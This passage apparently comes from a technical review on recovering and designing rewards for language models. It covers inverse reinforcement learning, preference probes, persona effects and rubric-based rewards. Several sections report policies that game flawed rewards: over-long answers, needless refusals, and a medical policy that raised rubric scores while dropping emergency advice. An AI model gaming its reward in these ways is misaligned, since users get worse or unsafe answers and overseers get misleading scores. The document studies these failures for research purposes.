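Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones for the same reason that choice frequencies reveal more than a ranking, though many other patterns of error don't have this advantage. Combining two kinds of data helps when each resolves an ambiguity that the other doesn't, but Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds leave similar ambiguities in a fixed environment.

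Rewards that fit equally well in one environment can have very different averages in another. Suppose an action succeeds half the time. A reward of 1 for either outcome and a reward of 10 for success and −8 for failure both average 1, so they lead to the same policy. If the action's success rate rises to 90%, the averages become 1 and 8.2. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on outcomes in this way, a reward that fits the training environment perfectly can have any average value for actions whose effects have changed.

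Some researchers choose one reward from all those that fit the observed behavior. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, use a central point of the set. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses a reward by least squares and gives guarantees on how accurately that reward can be estimated from a finite sample. These guarantees apply to the chosen reward, which may not be the one that produced the behavior.

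### Rewards recovered from language models

Computing the log ratio requires probabilities from both models, which companies often don't publish. *IR³* uses only samples. For each prompt, it takes one response from the trained policy and several from the model before training, then trains a network to give the trained policy's response the highest score. In the ideal case, the network's scores equal the log ratios plus a constant for each prompt.

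They tested this on policies that had learned to exploit flawed rewards, for example by writing too much or refusing too often. The recovered rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.89 or higher. New policies trained on the recovered rewards won between 48% and 52% of comparisons with the original policies.

Neither result shows that the recovered reward treats attributes correctly. As the first example showed, a formula can fit the true rewards closely and still give an attribute the wrong value. Comparing policies tests behavior, and the researchers acknowledge that several rewards can produce the same policy. They aim for a reward that accounts for the change in behavior, not necessarily the original reward.

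Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, try to measure how ambiguous the inferred reward is. They trained a model to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward, and collected pairs of 20-token completions from before and after training. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers a fixed network produces for each completion, and estimated a probability distribution over the weights rather than a single set. They added data in rounds and checked whether the volume of this distribution shrank, which they interpret as less ambiguity.

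The volume can shrink even if some weights remain unidentified. If two features always have the same value, the data can determine the sum of their weights but not how it divides between them. The volume falls as the sum becomes more certain, even though the division stays as uncertain as before. The approximation that Bou and colleagues use makes this worse because it treats the weights as independent. If each weight starts with a variance of 1, the approximation can give a variance of 0.01 when an exact calculation would give 0.50. An auditor could then report a precise weight for a feature whose weight the data barely constrain.

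Bou and colleagues also trained the original model with a reward that used the average of the recovered weights, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. This is good evidence that the recovered reward can replace the true one for reducing toxicity. But as with Abbeel and Ng's drivers, similar performance doesn't show that the weights are right.

*Learning from Failures* (2025) argues that earlier IRL studies of language models leave the reward ambiguous because they treat all pairs of responses equally. Its method gives failures a special role in learning the reward, and the paper says this provably reduces the ambiguity. Informative examples can rule out some rewards, but no example can separate two rewards that lead to the same behaviour everywhere.

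Another approach is to limit the reward to features that people can read. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) introduces PARED, which learns a reward from expert demonstrations using only a small set of named features, chosen by the developer, and their interactions. Training on this reward improved the base model, and brought further gains when it followed ordinary training on examples. Because the reward includes interactions, a nonzero double difference need not distort the weights. An attribute missing from the developer's list can still distort them, and better responses don't show that the list is complete.

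### The case for assuming a linear reward

Limiting the reward to a weighted sum of a few features removes most of the ambiguity. If the features vary independently enough, an analyst can regress the log ratios on them and get a single set of weights, up to a common scale factor.

But the regression gives weights even when the assumption is false, and those weights then depend on the sample, as they did for garages. In the token example, a sample with equal numbers of the four responses gives weights of 2 for showing the working and 3 for correctness, while a sample from the trained policy gives 2.8 and 3.5.

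In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) defend linear rewards as a choice for designers. They cite Ng and Russell's argument that linear rewards make the computation feasible and are usually sufficient, because designers can put any nonlinearity into the features. Weights are also easy to read, and people can set them by answering a few questions.

In their framework, a designer lists the basic aims of a task, finds something measurable for each, and drops measurements that others already account for. A person then chooses between hypothetical outcomes. When planning a trip, for example, someone might rather save 10 minutes than $5, but rather save $10 than 10 minutes. A minute is then worth between 50 cents and $1 to them, and further questions narrow the range.

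A reward designed this way is always additive in its features, but it may not match what the person wants. Someone might value a minute saved at 60 cents on an ordinary trip and at $3 on the way to the airport. The designer could capture this by adding a feature for minutes saved on airport trips, but only after noticing that the value of a minute depends on the trip.

Shi and Knox choose each question so that either answer leaves some weights possible. This ensures that the answers never conflict, which they present as an advantage, but it also means that the answers will fit a linear reward even if the person's preferences don't. To find out whether the preferences fit, the designer would have to offer the same trade of minutes for dollars on both kinds of trip.

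## Preference directions inside language models

The log-ratio method infers a reward from how training changed a policy's text. Researchers can also measure a policy's preferences by having it choose between many pairs of options and fitting a value to each option. They then search the policy's hidden states for a direction that predicts those values. They have found such directions, and one of them can control a model's choices. But finding a direction that predicts an option's total value doesn't show that the value is a sum over the option's attributes.

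### Fitting utilities to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, because the order can affect the answer. To turn the choices into numbers, they assumed that the utility of an outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

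P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is Thurstone's model with a separate variance for each outcome. Those variances complicate any test of additivity. A gap of 1 between two means produces a 92% preference if both variances are 0.25, but only 76% if both are 1. Equal choice frequencies therefore no longer imply equal gaps in value, and a researcher has to compare the fitted means.

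These utilities fit the choices of large models well. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven newer models on subjects such as animals and countries, and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. This is good evidence that the models rank outcomes consistently, but not that their utilities are additive, because every outcome gets its own utility and a ranking in which attributes interact can fit just as well.

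Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models come closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility, which is the sum of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. This doesn't show that a reward is additive over attributes, because expected utility sums over possible outcomes, only one of which will happen, while an additive reward sums over attributes that one outcome has all at once.

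They also calculated exchange rates between goods, and reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. For each good, they fitted a curve a ln N + b to the utility of N units. Each outcome contained only one good, so the curves can't show whether the values of two goods add up when both are present. A fixed exchange rate requires both goods to have the same slope a. If the utilities are 2 ln N and ln N, then 10 units of the first good are worth 100 units of the second, but 100 units of the first are worth 10,000 of the second.

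### The preference vector

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, applied this method to tasks. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two requests to complete, from a pool of 6,000 that included math problems, stories and harmful requests. They then fitted a linear probe, which predicts a task's utility u from the hidden state h near the end of the prompt:

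u = w · h + b

They call w the preference vector. On held-out tasks, the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. On topics left out of the probe's training, it was 0.834 and 0.872. A similar probe on a separate text-embedding model did worse, so the probe's accuracy doesn't come only from what the text is about.

To test whether the vector affects choices, the researchers added it to Gemma's hidden states for the words of the first task and subtracted it from those of the second. Going from strong subtraction to strong addition on the first task raised the probability of choosing that task from about 0.01 to 0.99. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Unlike the concept directions added at the last layer of a reward model, this vector was added at layer 23, so later layers processed it. The researchers chose the range of strengths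 after looking at the results, but the effect is too large for that choice to explain it.

The vector changed Qwen's choices much less than Gemma's, although the probe predicted Qwen's more accurately, so a direction can predict choices without controlling them. In a pilot on Qwen with ten pairs, the probability of choosing a task changed by at most 0.06 at about the strength used on Gemma, and by at most 0.17 at up to 40 times that strength.

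Other vectors also predict preferences. When Gilg and colleagues removed the original vector from Gemma's hidden states and fitted a new probe, the new probe predicted held-out tasks almost as well, though it failed on new topics. Removing the original vector while Gemma was choosing changed only 1% to 2% of its choices. An auditor who interprets the individual weights in w is therefore interpreting one of several directions that fit similar data.

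### A linear readout of a total

Like a reward head, a linear probe can reproduce an interaction exactly if the hidden state already contains it. Taking the double difference of both sides of the probe's equation gives

double difference of u = w · [h(both) − h(first only) − h(second only) + h(neither)].

This is zero if each attribute moves the hidden state by the same amount whether or not the other is present. A probe that is linear in the hidden state doesn't guarantee that, because the layers that compute the hidden state from the text are not linear in the text's attributes.

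Accuracy on the training tasks would show even less. Gemma's hidden state has 5,376 coordinates, and the researchers fitted the probe to only 4,000 tasks, so with no penalty on large weights, a linear probe could almost certainly match any 4,000 numbers, including random ones. The held-out results rule out this explanation and suggest that the network computes something close to the total value of a task, but they don't show how it computes that total.

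*Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review, describes a study of AI wellbeing by Ren and colleagues. Their linear probes predicted 82.9% of models' choices between experiences, almost as many as the 84.6% predicted by utilities fitted directly to the choices. Here too, each utility was a total for a whole experience and was not split into values for separate attributes.

### How a persona reverses a value

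A prompt can give a model a persona, a character with its own tastes. Gilg and colleagues paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. They gave Gemma each request followed by a reply that carried it out, and applied the probe at the end of the reply. With no persona prompt, harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones. With a prompt describing a cruel character who enjoys suffering, harmful tasks scored 1.15 higher.

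The double difference between harm and persona is 1.15 − (−4.52) = 5.67. Because the effect of harm changes sign between personas, no rescaling can remove this interaction. The probe had the same weights in both conditions, so the whole interaction must come from the hidden states.

One list of attribute values can't describe both personas. The average value of harm is about −4.0 if 10% of the conversations in a sample use the evil persona and about −1.7 if half do, but neither figure is right for any single conversation. An auditor who tested only the default assistant would find a strong aversion to harm and might wrongly conclude that the model has it under every prompt.

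A full reversal appeared clearly only in Gemma, and only at the end of a reply. At the end of the user's request, and in Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks shrank without changing sign. The text-embedding probe's gap also shrank under the evil persona, from −3.23 to −1.01, so the wording of the conversation may account for part of the change.

The evil persona's fitted utilities had a correlation of only −0.15 with the assistant's, so its preferences are not simply the assistant's reversed. The probe trained on the assistant predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of 0.24, so the personas evidently share part of the representation. But when the researchers trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights instead of prompting for it, the assistant probe's predictions had a correlation of −0.10 with the new utilities. A probe that works on the default assistant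 may therefore fail after training has changed a model's character, which is when an auditor would most need it.

### Expecting to succeed is not preferring

Other studies have found directions or coordinates that track how likely a model is to succeed at what it is doing. Likelihood of success differs from preference, because a model that would almost certainly succeed at writing a convincing phishing email if it tried could still choose any other task instead.

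In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B's hidden states that represents expected success. They generated 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. The axis is the average change in the hidden states from just before the text satisfies the rule to just after. When the model worked on competition math problems, moving its hidden states up the axis made it more likely to say its answer would be correct and less likely to backtrack.

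Training on preferences affects this axis. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model, each to pick a particular word from a list. The preferred word then had the highest value on the axis in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. But raising an option's value in the user's prompt didn't make the model choose that option more often. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in its own course of action, not how desirable a word is. The contrast with Gemma's preference vector supports this. However, the two experiments used different models, and Gilg and colleagues could hardly steer their Qwen model either.

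In a large set of chatbot conversations, questions about whether Taiwan is part of China had some of the lowest values on the axis. An auditor might report that the model dislikes the subject, when the low values may only reflect low confidence in giving a good answer.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to predict whether a model would reach the correct answer. The probe needed less than 1% of the hidden state's coordinates. Setting the top 1% to zero in one of four early layers reduced accuracy on a math test from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, while zeroing random coordinates left it at 74.6%. Zeroing the top 1% in layer 2 had little effect on factual recall. They caution that these coordinates may overlap with ones that have unusually large values, which could explain some of the drop in accuracy.

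This result is even further from a list of attribute values than a linear probe is, because the probe here is a two-layer nonlinear network that can create interactions itself. A few coordinates may be enough simply because the chance of success is a single number.

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, use a linear probe to predict the average reward a policy will earn on a prompt, which helps stabilize training. This average is the same for every response to the prompt, so it can't show which response the policy prefers.

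### Crossing two attributes in one task

Testing additivity requires tasks with both attributes, each one alone, and neither. Gilg and colleagues came close by prompting a model with conflicting tastes, such as loving cheese but finding math tedious, and giving it tasks like a math problem about cheese. The prompts' effects on the probe's output and on the model's choices had a correlation of 0.88, so the probe reflects how the model resolves the conflict. But they don't report whether the effect of a task's subject is the same for each type of task, as additivity requires.

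To calculate one, a researcher would keep the prompt fixed and fit utilities to four tasks. The following numbers are invented.

| Task | Utility |
|---|---|
| Story about trains | 0 |
| Story about cheese | 3 |
| Math problem about trains | −2 |
| Math problem about cheese | −1 |

The double difference is −1 − 3 − (−2) + 0 = −2, because cheese adds 3 points to a story but only 1 to a math problem. The researcher would need to repeat this with many subjects and wordings, because one story may be more appealing for unrelated reasons. Calculating the same double difference from the probe's predictions would show whether the probe captures the interaction.

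Lotteries can also test additivity, if the model values them at their expected utility. Suppose one coin toss decides between the story about trains and the math problem about cheese, and another decides between the story about cheese and the math problem about trains. Each gives a 50% chance of cheese and a 50% chance of math, so a model with additive utilities would be indifferent between them. With the numbers in the table, the first toss is worth −0.5 and the second 0.5, so the model would prefer the second.

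### Choices between options with listed attributes

In several experiments, language models choose between options with multiple attributes. Most of these experiments fit an additive formula to the choices, so they assume additivity instead of testing it. A few test whether changing the context changes the weights, but none includes a double difference between two attributes of the same option among its main results.

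*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) comes closest to hedonic regression. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues asked models to choose between hotel rooms that differed in price and six other attributes, then fitted an additive formula to the choices. An attribute's implicit price is its weight divided by the weight on price. The table shows the implicit price of hotel club access in Hong Kong dollars, with estimates for human guests from an earlier study.

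| Chooser | No user information | Student or leisure | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,874 | −190 | 9,746 |
| GPT-4o | 1,349 | 160 | 12,730 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 849 | No estimate | 92,562 |
| Human guests | 437 | 411 | 513 |

Describing the user as a budget-conscious student or a business traveler on expenses greatly changed the implied prices of room features. This is an interaction between persona and attributes, but the size of the change is misleading because each price is a feature's weight divided by the weight on money. If club access has a weight of 2 and each HK$1,000 has a weight of 1, access is worth HK$2,000. If the company pays and the weight on money drops to 0.02, access is worth HK$100,000, even though its own weight hasn't changed. The student prices are unreliable because the models chose the cheaper room more than 95% of the time, and Gemini always did,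 leaving few or no choices from which to estimate the value of anything else.

The prompt's wording also affected Llama's price for access, which fell from 1,874 to 864 when the researchers cut the statement that the club served breakfast and evening cocktails.

The formula assumes that, within each persona, a harbor view is worth the same on the 10th floor as on the 26th. The rooms include every combination of attributes, so adding a term for view times floor could test this assumption on the same data. The test is still needed even though the formula fits well, especially for Gemini.

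In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) also fitted an additive formula. They used language models' choices between drugs, policies or software with four attributes each. The formula predicted 80.4% of held-out choices. The models' inconsistency, rather than interactions between attributes, could explain the other 19.6%. When the researchers repeated a problem or changed the order of its options and attributes, two answers agreed only 73% of the time. Two other ways of modelling the choices gave similar overall results, but this doesn't rule out an interaction.

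The models also named the attribute that mattered most, and it matched the largest term in the additive formula 61.0% of the time. When the two differed, deleting the attribute with the largest term changed the choice in 59% of cases, while deleting the one the model had named changed it in 36%. The formula identified influential attributes better than the models' own explanations did, even if its weights are only averages.

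*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) also found that context changes the weights. It tested 12 models on purchases for pleasure or for practical use. Like people, the models chose premium products more often when buying for pleasure, but their sensitivity to price and quality didn't shift as people's does. The study tested whether purpose changes the weight on each attribute, but not whether price and quality interact.

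*Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) reports that language models standing in for survey respondents matched people's choices fairly well on single attributes, but not consistently on combinations. Summarizing each attribute separately can miss this kind of mismatch. For instance, if half of the chosen rooms have a view and half have club access, the rooms with a view could be the same as those with club access or entirely different. The finding doesn't test additivity, because differences between respondents could also produce it.

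Even the assumption that each option has a fixed value can fail. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that the odds between two options shift when a third is added that is clearly worse than one of them. Under the usual logistic model, a fixed utility for each option can't explain this shift, and experiments with only two options can't detect it. The weight of each feature can also be hard to identify. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), which studies choices between items such as names and numbers, many features occur together, so a regression can move weight from one to another.

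### Asking a model for its weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested language models' self-reports against weights the researchers had set. They invented 100 shoppers, such as Macbeth looking for a condo, and gave each random weights on five attributes. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each shopper without revealing the weights. They then used logistic regression on the models' new choices to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, the models stated how much weight they gave each attribute.

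| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned and learned weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Learned and stated weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Learned and stated weights, after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Learned weights and the original models' statements | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The last row shows that the models' reports weren't just guesses about what most people want. Training on correct reports for some shoppers improved the reports for others. It also improved the reports for new shoppers whose weights the models had never learned, where the correlation for GPT-4o rose from 0.46 to 0.71.

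In this experiment, the shoppers choose by a weighted sum and the regression fits one, so additivity is built in twice. For the new shoppers, only the regression assumes additivity. But the models still had to report one number per attribute, so they could not describe an interaction. If a model gave weight to natural light in large condos but not in small ones, its stated weight and the fitted weight could agree and both be wrong for every condo.

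Researchers could also use Plunkett and colleagues' method to test whether models can report interactions between attributes. They could train a model on the choices of a shopper who gives natural light a weight of 60 in large condos and 10 in small ones, then ask the model for both weights.

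## Training on a weighted sum of attributes

Developers can also design a reward to be a sum of attribute values, as ArmoRM's is for any given prompt. The sum then describes the reward exactly, but a policy that maximizes it may still write worse responses.

### Rules and rubrics

An early example comes from Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They worked at OpenAI and wanted a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. A language model estimates the probability that each of several statements about a response is true, such as that it contains a short apology or judgmental language. The total reward is

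reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + ... + wₙφₙ

where the φs are about 20 features based on these probabilities and the ws are their weights. To set the weights, the researchers generated four responses to each prompt, ranked them by written rules, and adjusted the weights until the total reward gave the same ranking as far as possible. This takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

In a human evaluation, the resulting policy avoided unsafe content 97.3% of the time and needless refusals 97.0% of the time. A policy trained on human safety ratings scored 100% and 84.7% on the same measures.

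Some features combine several statements. For example, the feature for an ideal refusal is the product of the probabilities of the statements that define such a refusal, so the reward is additive in its features but not in those statements.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a separate checklist, or rubric, for each prompt. One language model writes the criteria and labels each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Another model acts as a judge and decides which criteria a response meets. The reward is

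(w₁c₁ + ... + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + ... + wₖ)

where cᵢ is 1 if the response meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

Gunjal and colleagues compared this sum with a single overall grade from 1 to 10, which the judge gives the response based on the whole checklist. The overall grade gave the best results across medicine and science. Gunjal and colleagues consider the sum easier to interpret and control, but potentially brittle and hard to tune.

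### Equal weights, unequal effects

The weights in such a sum may not show how much each criterion affects the reward. Many judges give a continuous score, such as the log odds of answering "yes" rather than "no", and their scores separate passing and failing responses more widely on some criteria than on others. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain as the average score of responses that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. The criterion's effective weight is its assigned weight times its gain.

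Suppose three criteria have equal weights but gains of 30, 10 and 10. A response that meets only the first earns 30 points, while one that meets the other two earns 20, even though the developer meant all three to count equally. With Mistral-7B as the judge, Fan and colleagues found an average gain of about 22 and a standard deviation of about 9.

Rescaling the scores so that every gain is 1 made the rankings worse. The share of response groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. One reason is that dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise. If two criteria both have noise of 4 points but gains of 20 and 2, rescaling leaves them with noise of 0.2 and 2. Fan and colleagues instead limited how far any one criterion could separate two responses, which gave better rankings than the other methods they tested.

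Another approach is to give unreliable criteria less weight. In *ENCORE* (AAAI 2026), Li, Chen and colleagues had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules. For each rule they calculated the entropy of its ratings, which is high when the ratings are spread evenly over the possible scores. Rules with higher entropy were worse at identifying the response people preferred (correlation −0.93). They therefore make each rule's weight proportional to exp(−entropy/2), so a rule with entropy 0.5 gets about twice the weight of one with entropy 2.

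This gave 88.5% accuracy on RewardBench's safety tasks, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a gate like ArmoRM's. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. The researchers didn't train a policy on the reward.

Entropy is also an imperfect measure of reliability. A rule that gives every response the same score has zero entropy and would get the largest weight, although it never distinguishes between responses. A rule that uses all five scores equally often has the maximum entropy but could rank responses perfectly. The paper's theorem that high-entropy rules should get little weight avoids this problem only by assuming that such rules don't rate correct responses higher than incorrect ones. Giving less weight to a rule that is hard to judge also reduces the penalty for breaking it, even if the rule covers a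 serious harm.

### Buying off a failure

Suppose a user describes the symptoms of a heart attack. The rubric has one essential criterion, telling the user to call an ambulance, and four optional ones about style. Gunjal and colleagues give essential criteria a weight of 1.0 and optional ones 0.3, so the weights sum to 1.0 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2.

| Response | Ambulance | Style criteria met | Weighted sum | Sum with veto |
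|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt but safe | Yes | 0 of 4 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Polished but unsafe | No | 4 of 4 | 0.55 | 0 |

The unsafe response scores higher because its points for style exceed the points it loses for the missing advice. If only one criterion is essential and verdicts are yes-or-no, a developer can prevent this by giving that criterion more weight than all the others combined. Two essential criteria can't both have that much weight, because each would have to outweigh a total that includes the other.

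*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that policies learn to exploit this kind of compensation. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics, then used a language model to score its responses on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage uses detailed checklists like those used in training. Appropriateness uses separate criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

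| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall judgement of the same criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Training on the sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Two language models that compared medical answers without seeing a rubric also chose the original model's answers, in 66% and 94% of pairs.

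Grouping the same criteria and giving credit only when a response met every criterion in a group recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. A single overall judgement recovered slightly more. Shorter answers hardly helped, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. Even the best alternative left appropriateness far below the original model's, so changing how the criteria are combined solves only part of the problem.

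The incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and rescored them with the sum. Naming an extra item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than the change of about 1 point from a harmless paraphrase.

Training on weighted sums lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why it rose in writing.

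### Vetoes and their costs

A veto sets the whole reward to zero if a response fails an essential criterion, which intentionally makes the criteria interact. In the heart-attack example, the four style criteria are then worth 0.55 when the response mentions the ambulance and nothing when it doesn't.

Several recent methods use some form of veto. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the weighted sum by a series of pass-or-fail checks for reward hacking. For questions about images, *V-Rubrics* (2026) cancels the credit for a response that falls into a listed pitfall. *RUBAS* (2026), on AI agent safety, penalizes only the part of the score where the breach occurs, so high scores elsewhere can still compensate. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give zero reward to a response that fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Their method improved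 average results on 15 visual benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with rewarding correct final answers, but they changed several things at once and didn't test the veto separately.

Vetoes make the judge's mistakes more harmful. If a rubric has ten vetoes and the judge wrongly fails a flawless response on each one 5% of the time, only 60% of flawless responses keep their reward.

All-or-nothing groups can also leave a policy with nothing to learn from. Training algorithms such as GRPO compare several responses to the same prompt, and if all of them fail, all get zero. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested an extreme version in which each rubric was a single all-or-nothing group. In about two thirds of the sets of responses, every response got the same reward, so training couldn't favor any of them over the others.

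A softer rule may avoid both problems. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, reduce the credit for a criterion when the response probably fails a prerequisite. Citing evidence, for example, should earn less if the facts are wrong. For a criterion with one prerequisite, the adjusted score is

p × (q + (1 − q) × λ)

where p is the judge's score for the criterion, q is the probability that the response meets the prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit that remains if it doesn't. With p = 0.9, q = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.54. Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary sum, and setting it to 0 removes all credit when the prerequisite certainly fails.

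Lv and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with each rule. Its average score on medical, writing and legal benchmarks was 66.4 with the ordinary sum, 64.0 with strict removal of credit and 72.6 with the softer rule. The rules ranked in the same order for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Using the softer rule requires a person or another model to work out which criteria depend on which.

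### Limiting what each attribute can add

Developers can also limit compensation by transforming each reward before adding it. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start with separate reward models for attributes such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They call a response good on an attribute if people would prefer it to a reference response, and replace each reward r with

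u = log(1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))))

where r_ref is the reference response's reward. Under Bradley–Terry, u is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good. Adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities, so the total is the logarithm of the chance that the response is good on every attribute, if the judgements are independent.

The next table adapts an example from the paper. The raw rewards are differences from the reference responses.

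| Response | Chance helpful | Chance harmless | Sum of raw rewards | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 81% |
| Uneven | 99% | 45% | 4.39 | 45% |

The two responses have the same raw sum, but with the transformation and a penalty strength of 1, training favors the balanced response by a factor of 1.8. The transformation also adds little reward for making a very helpful response more helpful. Going from 99% to 99.9% raises the raw reward by 2.3 points but the transformed reward by only 0.009.

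The transformed reward is still a sum of one term per attribute. No term can rise above zero, whereas a raw reward has no upper limit, so a high score on one attribute makes up less for a low score on another. In experiments with a small PaLM 2 model, training on the transformed sum produced responses that improved on both helpfulness and harmlessness more often than training on the best weighted sum of raw rewards did.

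The method needs a suitable reference for every prompt. When Wang and colleagues used zero as the reference for all prompts, results were worse than with no transformation. The reference also acts as a hidden weight, because an attribute with a low reference soon stops affecting the reward. The judgements may not be independent either. If a response has a 90% chance of being helpful and a 90% chance of being harmless, the chance that it is both could be anywhere from 80% to 90%.

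The transformation also doesn't guarantee safety. Suppose a refusal has a 1% chance of being helpful and a 99% chance of being harmless, while a dangerous answer has a 99% chance of being helpful and a 2% chance of being harmless. The products are about 0.01 for the refusal and 0.02 for the dangerous answer, so the dangerous answer scores higher, although a veto would reject it.

### Compromises that no weights select

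Suppose a policy can write three responses, with scores for helpfulness and safety of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the weighted sums are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. At least one of the first two sums is always 5 or more, so no weights give the third response the highest sum. If the third response scored (6, 6), it would have the highest sum for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

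If training penalized the policy for moving away from the starting model, the policy would still sometimes write the (4, 4) response. With equal weights, a penalty strength of 1, and a starting model that writes all three responses equally often, training lowers that response's share from 33% to 16%. A weaker penalty lowers it further.

If only the average matters, a policy that picks at random between the first two responses is better than the compromise, because it averages (5, 5) rather than (4, 4). But if every response must score at least 3 for both helpfulness and safety, the random policy always fails and the compromise always passes. A safe but useless answer to one user doesn't help another who receives dangerous instructions.

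This limit applies to linear rewards, but other additive rewards can avoid it. If the developer takes the square root of each score before adding, the totals are 3.2, 3.2 and 4, and the compromise has the highest total.

### Attributes left off the list

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar conflict between rubric scores and overall quality, and attributed it to rubrics that leave out important kinds of failure. Combining the listed criteria differently may not help with those failures.

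*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how bad such omissions can be in theory. In its model, a person values several attributes, but an AI system maximizes a proxy that depends on only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so reducing one always makes room for more of another. The system can therefore raise the proxy by reducing any omitted attribute that is above its minimum.

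Their main theorem is that maximizing the proxy eventually pushes true utility to or below any given level, however low, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every continuous proxy that always increases with its listed attributes, whether or not it is a sum.

For example, suppose true utility is detail + accuracy, the proxy is detail alone, and limited resources keep exp(detail) + exp(accuracy) at or below 2. Each extra point of detail then uses more resources than the last, while each further point of accuracy given up frees fewer.

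| Accuracy | Most detail possible | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.05 | −0.55 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.49 | −0.51 |
| −5 | 0.69 | −4.31 |
| −10 | 0.69 | −9.31 |

A system that starts in the first row improves true utility at first. Further optimization sacrifices more and more accuracy for tiny gains in detail, which can never exceed 0.693.

Besides competition for resources, the theorem assumes that the person always prefers more of each attribute and that the system increases the proxy as far as possible. It also assumes that the possible outcomes above any given level of utility lie within a bounded region, so extreme outcomes are either impossible or bad.

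The result doesn't apply if the omitted attribute can't get very bad. If accuracy can't fall below −1, the system ends at a true utility of −0.51, slightly better than where it started. The result also fails if attributes trade off at a constant rate that matches their value. If the limit were detail + accuracy ≤ 0, each point of accuracy lost would allow one more point of detail, and true utility would never fall. Stopping early or adding a strong enough penalty for moving away from the starting model can also prevent the loss. If accuracy and detail can improve together without using up a shared resource, the theoretical model doesn't describe the situation.

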